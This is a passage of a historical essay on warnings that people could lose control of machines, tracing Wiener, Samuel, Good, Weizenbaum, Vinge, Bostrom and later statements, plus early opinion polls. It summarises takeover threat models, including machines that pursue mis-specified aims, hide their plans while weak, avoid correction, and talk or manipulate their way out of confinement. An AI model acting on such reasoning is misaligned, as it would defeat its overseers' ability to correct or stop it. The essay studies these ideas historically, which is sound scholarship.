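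So Turing seems to have meant what he said about the possibility, while enjoying his listeners' discomfort. He was hardly frightened himself. The only safeguard he suggested was the power switch, and he kept encouraging people to build the machines. He thought that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs", provided that scientists keep conjecture separate from proven fact. He is therefore a rather weak example of an expert warning. He understood the machines better than almost anyone and described a way people could lose control, but he gave little argument for the last step and did not ask anyone to act on it.

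### What Wiener feared before 1960

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in living things and machines. One of its central ideas is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct what it does next, as a driver does when steering. In his book *Cybernetics* (1948), he worried mainly about work. He expected the new machines to devalue routine mental work, as earlier machines had devalued manual labor.

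The next year *The New York Times* asked Wiener to describe the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) explains why the article never ran. The Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for another. Wiener wrote one, but the paper then asked for the first draft back so it could combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico by then, and he gave up. The second draft stayed in the MIT archives until an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found it in December 2012. People now often quote the essay, but it can't have frightened newspaper readers in 1949, because the paper didn't publish it.

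Much of Wiener's essay is about jobs. He foresaw factories with almost no employees, and "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if employers went on valuing workers as they did. But near the end he described two ways machines themselves could go wrong. They might obey too literally, doing what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do", or they might disobey. If a machine learns from experience, he wrote, every degree of independence people give it is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compared such machines to a genie that won't go back into its bottle and may not be friendly.

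Wiener didn't always distinguish between two very different dangers, that machines would obey us literally and that they would defy us. In the early 1950s he put little weight on defiance. His 1950 warning about machines that are helpless by themselves was about the people who would use them. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which Samuel (1981) quotes and dates to 1952, Wiener wrote that the dangers were "not those of an independent will" and that the machines would merely embody human stupidity and shortcomings.

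By 1960 Wiener had a new reason to worry, because learning machines, which were still only a proposal in 1949, had started to beat people at games. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, obscures this change by presenting his warning about machines that would win a war on points as part of the 1949 essay. The words are from his 1960 paper.

### The argument of 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published a version of it on 6 May 1960. Wiener started by disputing the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He argued that learning machines find strategies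 their makers did not foresee, act faster than people can judge what they are doing, and pursue the aim as people stated it, whether or not it is what people meant.

His evidence for unforeseen strategies was Samuel's program for playing draughts (checkers). Such a program scores each legal move by rating the resulting position on several measures, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces are left. It multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. A person chooses the initial weights. Later the program pauses play and uses the record of its wins and losses to adjust the weights in favour of the kinds of position that led to wins.

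In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives an example in which the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move rates 2 for command and 5 for mobility, another rates 3 and 2, and pieces make no difference. With weights of 9 and 4, the moves score 38 and 35, so the program plays the first. With weights of 10 and 3, they score 35 and 36, so it plays the second. The programmer never chose between these moves; he only wrote the rule by which the program's games change the weights.

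Wiener reported that such a program could clearly beat its author after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that it escapes "from the completely effective control of the man who has made" it. This is too strong if control means being able to correct, stop or redirect the machine. Samuel could no longer predict his program's moves, but he could still switch it off or change it. In 1964 Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at the game and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice.

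In Wiener's argument, unpredictable machines are dangerous because they are fast. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but they may do so long after it has finished. He compared this to driving a car into a wall before one's senses and muscles have had time to respond. The machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than its owner, only faster at the task. Turing's argument, by contrast, applies only once machines think better than people.

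Wiener explained the danger of a badly stated aim with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man with a talisman that grants three wishes asks for £200. A representative of the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. The wish did not mention the son, so it did not protect him. Wiener expected automatic machines to be just as literal. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, he may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

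Each of these problems is manageable alone. People can correct a slow machine with the wrong aim once they see what it is doing. A fast machine with exactly the right aim is useful, and a surprising strategy may be a better one. The danger comes when the aim is slightly wrong, the machine finds an unexpected way to achieve it, and nobody can intervene in time. Wiener wrote that people who use such a machine must be sure they have given it the purpose they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

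### A war game, worked through

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that the military would use learning machines to help decide when to fire its missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on a war game instead, and define winning in the game's rules.

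Here is how that could go wrong, with invented numbers. The officers who write the rules give 3 points for every enemy base destroyed and take away 1 for every base lost. They don't mention cities because they assume everyone wants the cities to survive. The machine plays thousands of games and tries many policies. A cautious one destroys 4 enemy bases and loses 2, which scores 10 points. A sudden all-out attack destroys 10 and loses 8, which scores 22. In a real war, the enemy's reply to that attack would also burn down every city in the country, but the score doesn't count cities, so the machine learns to choose the attack.

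The officers may not notice the mistake during training, because they judge the machine by the same score and see it win more and more often. In a real crisis the machine chooses the attack within seconds. Someone on the staff might have objected after studying the plan for an hour, but there isn't time. The machine follows its rules exactly and wins what Wiener called "a nominal victory on points", but it sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

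The obvious repair is to take away a great many points for each lost city. Wiener accepted that this kind of repair works within limits. He wrote in 1964 that a machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had expressly included survival in the definition of winning. But the repair fixes only an omission that somebody has noticed. The size of the penalty would also be a guess, since nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Wiener suspected that the guesses would be too low, because generals and missile companies would have less to do if everyone agreed that a nuclear war would be pure self-destruction.

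Wiener had little evidence that anyone was building such a machine. In 1964 he said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were toying with the idea. His example therefore shows how a learning machine could cause a catastrophe, but it is very little evidence of how likely one was.

### Why an off switch might not be enough

Another of Wiener's examples was the sorcerer's apprentice from Goethe's poem. The boy is supposed to fill a tub with water, but he is lazy and uses one of his master's spells to make a broom do it. When the tub overflows, he finds that he has forgotten the words that stop the broom, and he nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes home. In the 1960 paper, Wiener added that even if the right spell had been somewhere in the sorcerer's library, the boy might have drowned while looking it up.

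A way of stopping a machine is therefore useful only if people can find it in time and know that they should use it. Wiener compared people who don't know this to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand up because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies. The owner of the bottle factory could likewise have stopped production on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to.

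Wiener's worry that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off" is a good answer to Turing's idea of cutting the power at strategic moments, although Wiener did not present it as one. Turing's suggestion works only if people can recognise those moments.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener advised routing feedback through people, so that they could compare the results with what they wanted and turn back. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile that steered itself by photoelectric devices, unless it had a handle for taking over when it was about to hit a tree. For translation he recommended a machine with an expert human translator as its critic and teacher. He thought failsafe devices, which ensure that a machine breaks down harmlessly if it does break down, were useful against dangers that engineers already understand but nearly useless against those nobody has recognised.

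None of this was a call to stop. Wiener ended the 1960 paper by rejecting the assumption that people should use their new powers as fast as possible, and by asking scientists to imagine where those powers might lead.

Wiener also made a much weaker argument in the same paper, based on slavery. Owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he said, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman master, and that the takeover Butler foresaw likewise comes nearer as machines operate at a higher level. But slaves get round their masters because they have wishes of their own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. The war game doesn't depend on this comparison, and including it gave his critics something easy to attack.

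### Samuel's refutation

According to Pessimists Archive, Wiener's warnings made headlines, and the coverage treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. The main reply came from Arthur Samuel, whose program had provided Wiener's evidence, and appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Samuel had an interest in the matter because he worked for IBM, which had spent years telling the public that computers were harmless, but he also knew more than Wiener did about how the program worked.

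The central passage, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces with some cuts, begins with the words "A machine is not a genie". It makes three claims:

1. A machine has no will.
2. Nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, unless it malfunctions.
3. Whatever intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that he specified.

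Machines certainly had no will in 1960, and pointing this out is a fair reply to the comparison with slaves. It would also have been a fair reply to the unfriendly genie of 1949, if anyone had been able to read about it. But it doesn't answer the examples of the war game and the bottle factory. The officers left the cities out of the war game machine's instructions, and a machine with a will might have questioned that. The machines in both examples cause disasters because they carry out their instructions and have no wish to do anything else.

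The claim that nothing comes out except what people put in has two meanings. It may mean that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and data, which Wiener didn't deny. Or it may mean that the programmer knows in advance what the program will do, which people need to be true to feel safe. Samuel's own program is a counterexample to the second meaning. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. The program also learned from its opponents' play, so Samuel hadn't put in all of the data himself.

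Turing had dealt with this objection in his February 1947 lecture. He agreed that computers only carried out the processes people gave them, and that users understood in principle what was going on, but he asked whether people always had to use them that way. He thought this described how people used computers at the time, and that learning machines would change it.

Samuel came closest to the real disagreement when he claimed that the intentions are the programmer's. He accepted that people must be careful to give a machine the purpose they really want, and used a thermostat as his example. Anyone who wants the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit in the morning should set it to 70 and not to 32, but they can then go to sleep, because the thermostat will not decide during the night that it prefers 32.

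The example works because a temperature is one number, the owner knows which number he wants, and a mistake only leaves him with a cold house for a morning. It is much harder to write down everything a country wants from a war. Samuel also allowed for "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from the original ones, and Wiener expected trouble from exactly these. In the war game, the officers intended to win, and the all-out attack was a subsidiary intention that followed from their rules but would have horrified them.

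Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing would have had little objection to the second view, since, as Proudfoot notes, he thought that people were machines of a kind. Wiener didn't have to choose, because his argument depends only on a fast machine, a learning procedure and a mistake in the instructions.

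Samuel mentioned one possible exception, the neural net, a machine made of many simple connected units. Nobody would know its internal connections, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. He was not worried about the nets of his day, because the largest were nearer in size to the nervous system of a flatworm than to a human brain. He thought if practical machines of this type ever appeared, people would have to look at them much more closely than he or Wiener had.

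The refutation succeeds against the fear that a machine will turn on its makers out of its own desire, which is how many people imagined the danger. It also rightly puts the responsibility on the people who write the instructions. But Wiener could agree with nearly all of it and still be worried. He and his critic disagreed about whether people could state their purposes well enough, and notice their mistakes soon enough, when the machine was much more complicated than a thermostat.

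### Samuel looks back

Wiener died in 1964. In March 1981 Samuel, then at Stanford, sent comments on Wiener's 1952 paper to the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works. In his covering letter Samuel said he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

He called the 1952 paper level-headed but saw in the later writings "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see the computer do a great deal of good and his fears prove "largely unjustified". His evidence was that twenty years had passed and things had gone well, and he offered no new argument about machines that pursue a badly stated aim.

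Samuel's explanation of why Wiener was so calm in 1952 makes this less reassuring. Wiener had thought that computers would always be far inferior to brains because their parts took up so much more space. By 1981, as Samuel pointed out, engineers were about to put a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square, and computers were handling information in ways Wiener had thought beyond them. Samuel still agreed with Wiener's 1952 conclusion that the danger did not come from an independent will, but one of Wiener's reasons for being calm was disappearing.

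Samuel seems to have noticed the problem. The computer file containing the letter also holds other passages, apparently from earlier drafts. In one, he wrote that Wiener's obsession would have been "greatly increased had he envisioned these recent developments". In another, he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener would probably have rejected the complaint, because he blamed people as well. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he had attacked "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they let them avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions.

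## Did the warnings keep the same content after 1960?

The warnings kept only part of their content after 1960. By the mid-1960s, writers had already described in print the main ways of losing control that worry people now. Later writers stressed different ones, expected trouble at very different times and recommended contradictory remedies. The founders of AI research rarely warned the public about any of this, though they discussed it among themselves more than people often suppose.

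### Three ways to lose control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for at least three mechanisms:

- **Surrendered judgement.** People let machines make more and more decisions, until they no longer have the skill, the will or the time to take them back.
- **Wrong aims.** A machine pursues the aim people gave it, which isn't quite what they wanted, and they notice too late. Wiener's war game works this way.
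- **Outgrowing.** Machines become so much more capable than their makers that the makers can't hold them in check, as Turing expected.

Suppose a city lets a computer program run its water supply. The program works well for thirty years, the engineers who could run the pumps by hand retire, and the council can't do without the program even when council members dislike the results. The council has then surrendered its judgement. If the council tells the program to keep costs down, and the program saves money by putting off repairs until the mains burst, the aim was wrong. If the program redesigns itself until it can predict and block every attempt to change it, it has outgrown the council.

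Only the outgrowing mechanism requires a machine more intelligent than people. The mechanisms also require different safeguards, since better instructions for the program would not have preserved the engineers' skills.

### Seven warnings compared

The earliest of the seven warnings in the table comes from an article in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. The warning reached business readers through Burck's long feature in *Fortune* magazine, *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) followed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 and defended it that April in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological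 Singularity* (1993), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The last two are a statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in May 2023, and Amodei's essay of September 2026.

| Warning | What the machine does | Why people can't stop it | How soon | Who is warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Kobler, in Burck | Gives tidy answers to questions that need human values | They stop using their own judgement, or have no time to | Already happening | An academic and a psychologist | Human review before machine decisions affect people |
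| Good, 1965 | Designs ever better machines | It is far more intelligent than they are | Probably before 2001 | A statistician, Turing's wartime colleague | Build it soon, and have it explain how to control it |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Takes over work that needs human understanding | They come to see themselves as machines and no longer object | Already happening | A computer scientist | Keep some tasks away from computers |
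| Vinge, 1993 | Thinks far faster than its keepers | It talks its way out of confinement | Between 2005 and 2030 | A mathematician and novelist | None he trusted; he preferred using computers to make people more intelligent |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Pursues a goal that leaves out what people value | It hides its plans until it is too strong | A sizeable chance of human-level AI by about 2050 | A philosopher | Solve the problem of control before building it |
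| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Hundreds of AI researchers, executives and others | Make the risk a global priority |
| Amodei, 2026 | Takes over the internet as a swarm of agents | The agents work with little supervision | Six to twelve months | The head of an AI company | Slow the pace and spend more time on safeguards |

The warnings of 1964 and 1976 are mostly about surrendered judgement, with Good as the exception. By 1993 the main worry is outgrowing, and Bostrom's book returns to wrong aims to explain why outgrowing would be disastrous. But seven famous warnings are a small sample, and the pattern can change with the selection. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe from 1863 to 1993, but leaves out both Wiener's 1960 paper and Weizenbaum's book. A reader of that list could easily conclude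 that outgrowing had always been the main worry.

Those who warned that people would surrender their judgement to machines thought this had already begun. Those who warned that machines would outgrow people gave dates, and even one author's dates could vary a great deal. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed 1978, but three years later he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the century.

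The kind of people giving the warnings has changed even more. According to Burck, some computer people complained in 1964 that Johnson and Kobler must think computer owners were vastly stupid or wanted to destroy themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction.

That statement is poor evidence that the content of the fear has stayed the same. Its single 22-word sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't mention how extinction would come about. Someone could sign it whether they feared an AI with the wrong aims or terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus.

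### Handing over decisions

Burck sorted the fears of 1964 into three kinds. Computers might cause intolerable unemployment, they might become so intelligent that people felt humiliated, or their "neat, clean decisions" might tempt people to stop making the important ones themselves. Johnson and Kobler illustrated the third with a new highway. A computer can plot the route from physical measurements, but the route may not take into account whether the road will be ugly. The planners could still consider this, but they don't because the route looks like a complete answer. Johnson and Kobler thought that people already wanted to escape responsibility and that computers made it easier. They also shared Wiener's worry that military systems would act before the officers nominally in charge had time to judge.

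The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck's readers why the decisions themselves might be bad. People serve many motives at once, even when they think they are concentrating on one thing, while a computer works only on the problem somebody has set it. This is harmless in technical work, where success is easy to define, but it matters a great deal in moral, military or political decisions, because the standards for a good decision there are as complicated as human motives. Neisser therefore feared wrong aims, especially because people were inclined to surrender their judgement.

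Burck himself was not very worried. He called Johnson and Kobler's warnings "a one-sided case" based on supposition, although he thought only fools would ignore them. Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, quoted Burck's description of the fear as if it were Burck's own prediction. In the 1964 article, Burck was reporting other people's fears, and he ended by saying he expected humanity to make the most of the computer.

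He was calm mainly because of competition. He argued that smarter rivals would easily beat a company that left its judgement to a computer. This argument works if the computer decides worse than people and the damage shows quickly. If its decisions are slightly better, or nearly as good and much cheaper, the companies that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.

Burck had assumed that the existence of warnings was itself evidence that people would heed them. In 1966 a writer named Cade made the opposite argument about nations, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. If a government limits the information it gives a superhuman machine, the machine's advice will be poor. If it sets no limits, it has virtually surrendered the country to the machine's judgement. If it refuses to use such a machine, a country that accepts one will dominate it. In Cade's account, leaders see the danger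 clearly and give up control anyway, so warning them does not help.

Weizenbaum objected to some uses of computers even if they worked. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", took Weizenbaum's book to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In his reply, Weizenbaum pointed out that he had written the opposite and could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because a computer could not be brought up as a human child is. He confirmed that one of his main points was that computers should not do certain jobs. He thought psychotherapy by machine would teach patients to regard themselves as objects, and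 he doubted that anyone could call the result a cure.

Much of this falls outside loss of control, because a hospital that regrets using a computer therapist can switch it off. It comes closer to loss of control when people no longer believe they can offer anything better than the machine. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's view that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanistic image of humanity. On that view, people give up control through what they come to believe about themselves, long before any machine resists them.

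### Machines that design machines

Good's argument was about the machines rather than their users. His 1962 chapter gives the steps in more detail than the famous passage of 1965:

1. Researchers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. At many times the expense, they build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby. A little more money makes it a baby Newton or better.
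3. They educate it, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.
4. Science then develops explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor. If each later machine takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and any number of generations fits into 24 months. If each improvement is harder and takes twice as long, the first three take 12, 24 and 48 months, or seven years in total. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no evidence that the first pattern was more likely than the second.

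Good also didn't intend the argument mainly as a warning. His 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often drop that condition. The web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, rightly stresses that Good did not expect people to work out for themselves how to control the machine.

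In 1959, as Muehlhauser records, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why cutting the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could pick older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good's machine would escape human control, despite Turing's power switch, because people would surrender their judgement to it by choosing to follow its advice.

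By 1998 Good had changed his mind about whether to build the machine. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, gave him an award that year and asked him for a biography. In it he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat found the biography among Good's papers after his death, and notes that nobody had read it out at the ceremony. Over almost forty years Good kept the same mechanism but moved from hope to despair, which shows that the fear attached to an argument can change even when its content doesn't.

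In 1962 Good imagined American and Russian machines connecting by satellite and becoming one, "a possible route to world government". Fiction soon turned this hope into a threat. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, the two superpowers' defence computers link up and rule by threatening to fire the missiles. KQED, an American public broadcaster, describes film computers as moving from domination of a spaceship, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), to domination of the world in *Colossus*. The films did come out in that order, but Jones's novel was published two years before *2001: A Space Odyssey* was released.

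### From rebellion to indifference

Vinge argued that locking up a superintelligent machine is impractical. He asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners in a house, thinking a million times faster than their masters. At that rate, a master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner almost two years to plan the next one. Sooner or later the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Like Good in 1970, Vinge assumed that the keepers want something from the machine. Keepers could prevent this kind of escape by ignoring everything the machine told them, but then they would have had no reason to build it.

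Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, widened the subject in his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines because they could all copy themselves, so one mistake could spread without further help from people. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. He also reprinted a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, which is Butler's argument almost unchanged.

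None of this answered Samuel's objection that a machine has no will. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted the objection but still warned about AI. It dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and argued that the danger was an AI's indifference to people, since a powerful AI may have other uses for the scarce resources they need to live.

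Bostrom developed this into the argument that now carries most of the weight:

1. A machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any final goal.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after someone has switched the machine off or changed its goal.
3. A machine that plans well will therefore try to gain resources and avoid correction, whatever its final goal is.
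4. While it is weak, the best way to avoid correction is to behave well.

Bostrom's argument combines the fear that machines will have the wrong aims with the fear that they will outgrow us. People fail to intervene in Wiener's war game because the machine is too fast for them, and in Bostrom's account because it has foreseen that they will try. Burck thought that handing over decisions would stop being a problem once computers were more intelligent than people, since their judgement would then be better too. Bostrom rejects this in the first step of his argument, because a machine with excellent judgement about means may still pursue the wrong end.

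The argument rests on the large assumption that the machine has a fairly stable goal and makes long-range plans, but it doesn't require the machine to have malice or feelings. The idea of a machine hiding its plans wasn't new either. Muehlhauser finds it in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program spreads through computer networks and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

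Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reached a similar diagnosis in *Human Compatible* (2019) and cited Wiener for it. He blamed the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, and he proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. This would do little to stop people surrendering their judgement to machines, because even a machine that defers perfectly to its owner is no help if the owner has stopped thinking.

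Amodei's 2026 warning is closer to Wiener's than to Good's. A swarm of agents might take over the internet by being fast, numerous and good at hacking, without surpassing people at everything else.

### How silent were the founders of AI?

The main evidence against a constant fear among experts is that McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who led AI research from the 1950s, spent far more effort promising intelligent machines than warning about them, even though they expected rapid progress. In 1957 Simon claimed that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2016). He also predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and Burck found him still confident with three years to go. *The history of digital ethics* reports that when other people in computing discussed ethics in the 1960s, they were concerned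 with privacy, data security and power through information.

Others were calm because they thought the machines were far off. Samuel told Burck that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost over a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But he also wrote that the brain has 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10 billion at those prices.

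The founders knew about the warnings. Minsky opened a paper from around 1960 with a visitor to Earth who hears that computers must be restrained before they overwhelm people "by might, persuasion" or unbearable truths (excerpted in Afflictor's *We Are On The Threshold Of An Era*). He seems to have found the warning funny. In 1966 he wrote that programs able to improve themselves would start "a rapid evolutionary process" (reprinted in Scientific American). He left open whether people could keep some sort of control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

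The best evidence of what the field thought comes from a meeting in June 1972, when ten men, most of them AI researchers, discussed the social implications of their work at a villa on Lake Como. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who ran AI research at Edinburgh, organised it and put papers by Good and Weizenbaum on the reading list. The group's list of risks included people becoming less free as machines took over their decisions, and "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". They also feared cut-throat international competition, political megalomaniacs and automatic city systems that disregarded human values.

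After writing the list, they decided the field needed more time to develop. Their main answer to loss of control was research on programs that could understand other programs. McCarthy thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but said it was "too early to speculate". Michie tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but couldn't find the money or the participants.

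Michie also gave a questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nearly all the participants expected human-level machines to be more than twenty years away, and most thought that AI would enrich human culture. Some people may have skipped the takeover question because they thought it silly, in which case the whole group was less worried than the answers suggest. Even so, many experts in 1972 took the risk seriously without treating it as urgent.

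Powell considers it disingenuous to claim that it was too early, since the group speculated freely about everything except limits on their own research. She points to money, because a critical review of British AI research by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to cost Michie much of his funding, and over the same months the conference added benefits to its agenda alongside threats. Money explains Michie's caution better than that of the Americans, who didn't depend on British grants. McCarthy had another motive, because he expected AI to help people choose better policies. There was also an innocent reason to wait, since nobody in 1972 had a program capable enough to test a safeguard on.

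Powell's second criticism is that the group focused so much on future human-level machines that they neglected harms closer at hand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew the same criticism when he left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. The researcher Margaret Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate language and other present harms "to worry about something farther off". So for at least as long as experts have discussed losing control, they have disagreed about which dangers deserve attention.

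Some experts feared losing control to machines throughout these decades, but the people with the most influence over AI gave the fear little weight until recently. Good and Weizenbaum were unusual in how much they published about the dangers, so quoting only them makes the profession look far more worried than it was. The founders' public confidence doesn't show that they had examined the danger and dismissed it, since at Lake Como they wrote it down and left it for later.

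## Has the amount of fear stayed the same?

In the *New York Times*, the share of articles on AI that mentioned losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. The evidence for earlier decades comes from scattered surveys, in which pollsters mostly asked about jobs, privacy or being treated as a number. In a 1971 Canadian survey that came closer to the subject than most, 28% of people expected computers to take over their personal lives. But pollsters asked different questions of different kinds of people, so their results can't show whether the fear was rising or falling.

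### The 1960s

Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, reviewed more than two dozen science-fiction stories and found that the machine that turns on its maker "no longer seems to be a major theme". She suggested that this was partly because she had looked for computers, which usually can't move about, and had left out most robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics had also made obedient robots fashionable. But she thought the fear might still disturb the public. A local newspaper had tried to comfort readers with "uneasy feelings that machines may one day take over the world" by reminding them that they could always pull out the plug.

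A 1963 survey of Americans, which Robert Lee published in 1970, found two attitudes to computers. One was that they were beneficial tools of mankind, and the other was that they were "awesome thinking machines". The two attitudes were independent, so people who thought computers useful were about as likely as anyone else to find them awesome.

This affects how we should read many later polls. If 70% of people say that computers have made life better, we can't conclude that the other 30% are afraid of computers, or that the 70% aren't. Someone can be glad of a computer that forecasts the weather and still worry about what computers will become.

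In 1965 the polling firm Louis Harris & Associates asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. According to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 8% said yes, and more than three in four said it would make no difference. The question was about people's own jobs, so it did not measure fear of losing control to machines.

### Canada in 1971

In June 1971 interviewers visited 1,030 heads of household across Canada on behalf of the federal Department of Communications, which wanted to know how people would receive a computer terminal in the home. The sample was close to random, and the pollsters put the margin of error at about three percentage points. The interviewers read out statements for and against computers, and people said how far they agreed. These are some of the results from Canadian Facts' *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972):

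| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43% | 38% |
| Computers will make people think less | 55% | 38% |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | 29% |
| Computers will cause unemployment | 71% | 24% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
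| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |

The Harris poll's 8% and the Canadian survey's 71% figure for unemployment six years later don't reliably show that fear for jobs rose, because the questions were different. Harris asked people about their own work, while the Canadians were judging the effect on the whole country. People seem to have expected most of the trouble to happen to others. In the same Canadian survey, 84% said that computers would change their own lives only somewhat or not at all, while half said that computers would change the lives of today's children greatly or entirely.

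The statement about computers taking over comes closest to a fear of losing control, but it is ambiguous. Someone who agreed may have imagined machines giving orders, or only a lot of computerised bills. Only 4% agreed strongly. Twice as many people expected computers to take over as thought that computers could think like humans. So at least half of those who expected a takeover did not believe that the computers of 1971 could think like humans, though some may have been thinking of later machines.

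The pollsters also used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. They called the largest group "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", but its most typical statements were that people are going too far with computers, that computers will cause unemployment and that they will make people think less. The takeover statement was less typical. A respondent could therefore score high on "loss of control" because they worried about work and felt treated like a number.

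The beliefs that computers can think like humans and that they can make some important decisions better than people fell into a different group, so being impressed by computers was apparently separate from being afraid of them. The most fearful people were outside paid work, such as pensioners, students and housewives, and they expected computers to change children's lives dramatically. Canadian Facts thought these people probably knew the least about computers.

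Before the main survey, the company had held small group discussions in Toronto and Montreal. One of the fears its researchers noted in Montreal was of "man being taken over by 'robots'". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the moderator's script may have prompted the fear. The moderator began by telling participants that modern life was complex and hard to manage, and that they might feel "not in control of decisions which affect our lives", and then asked them to imagine a machine in their home in 1980.

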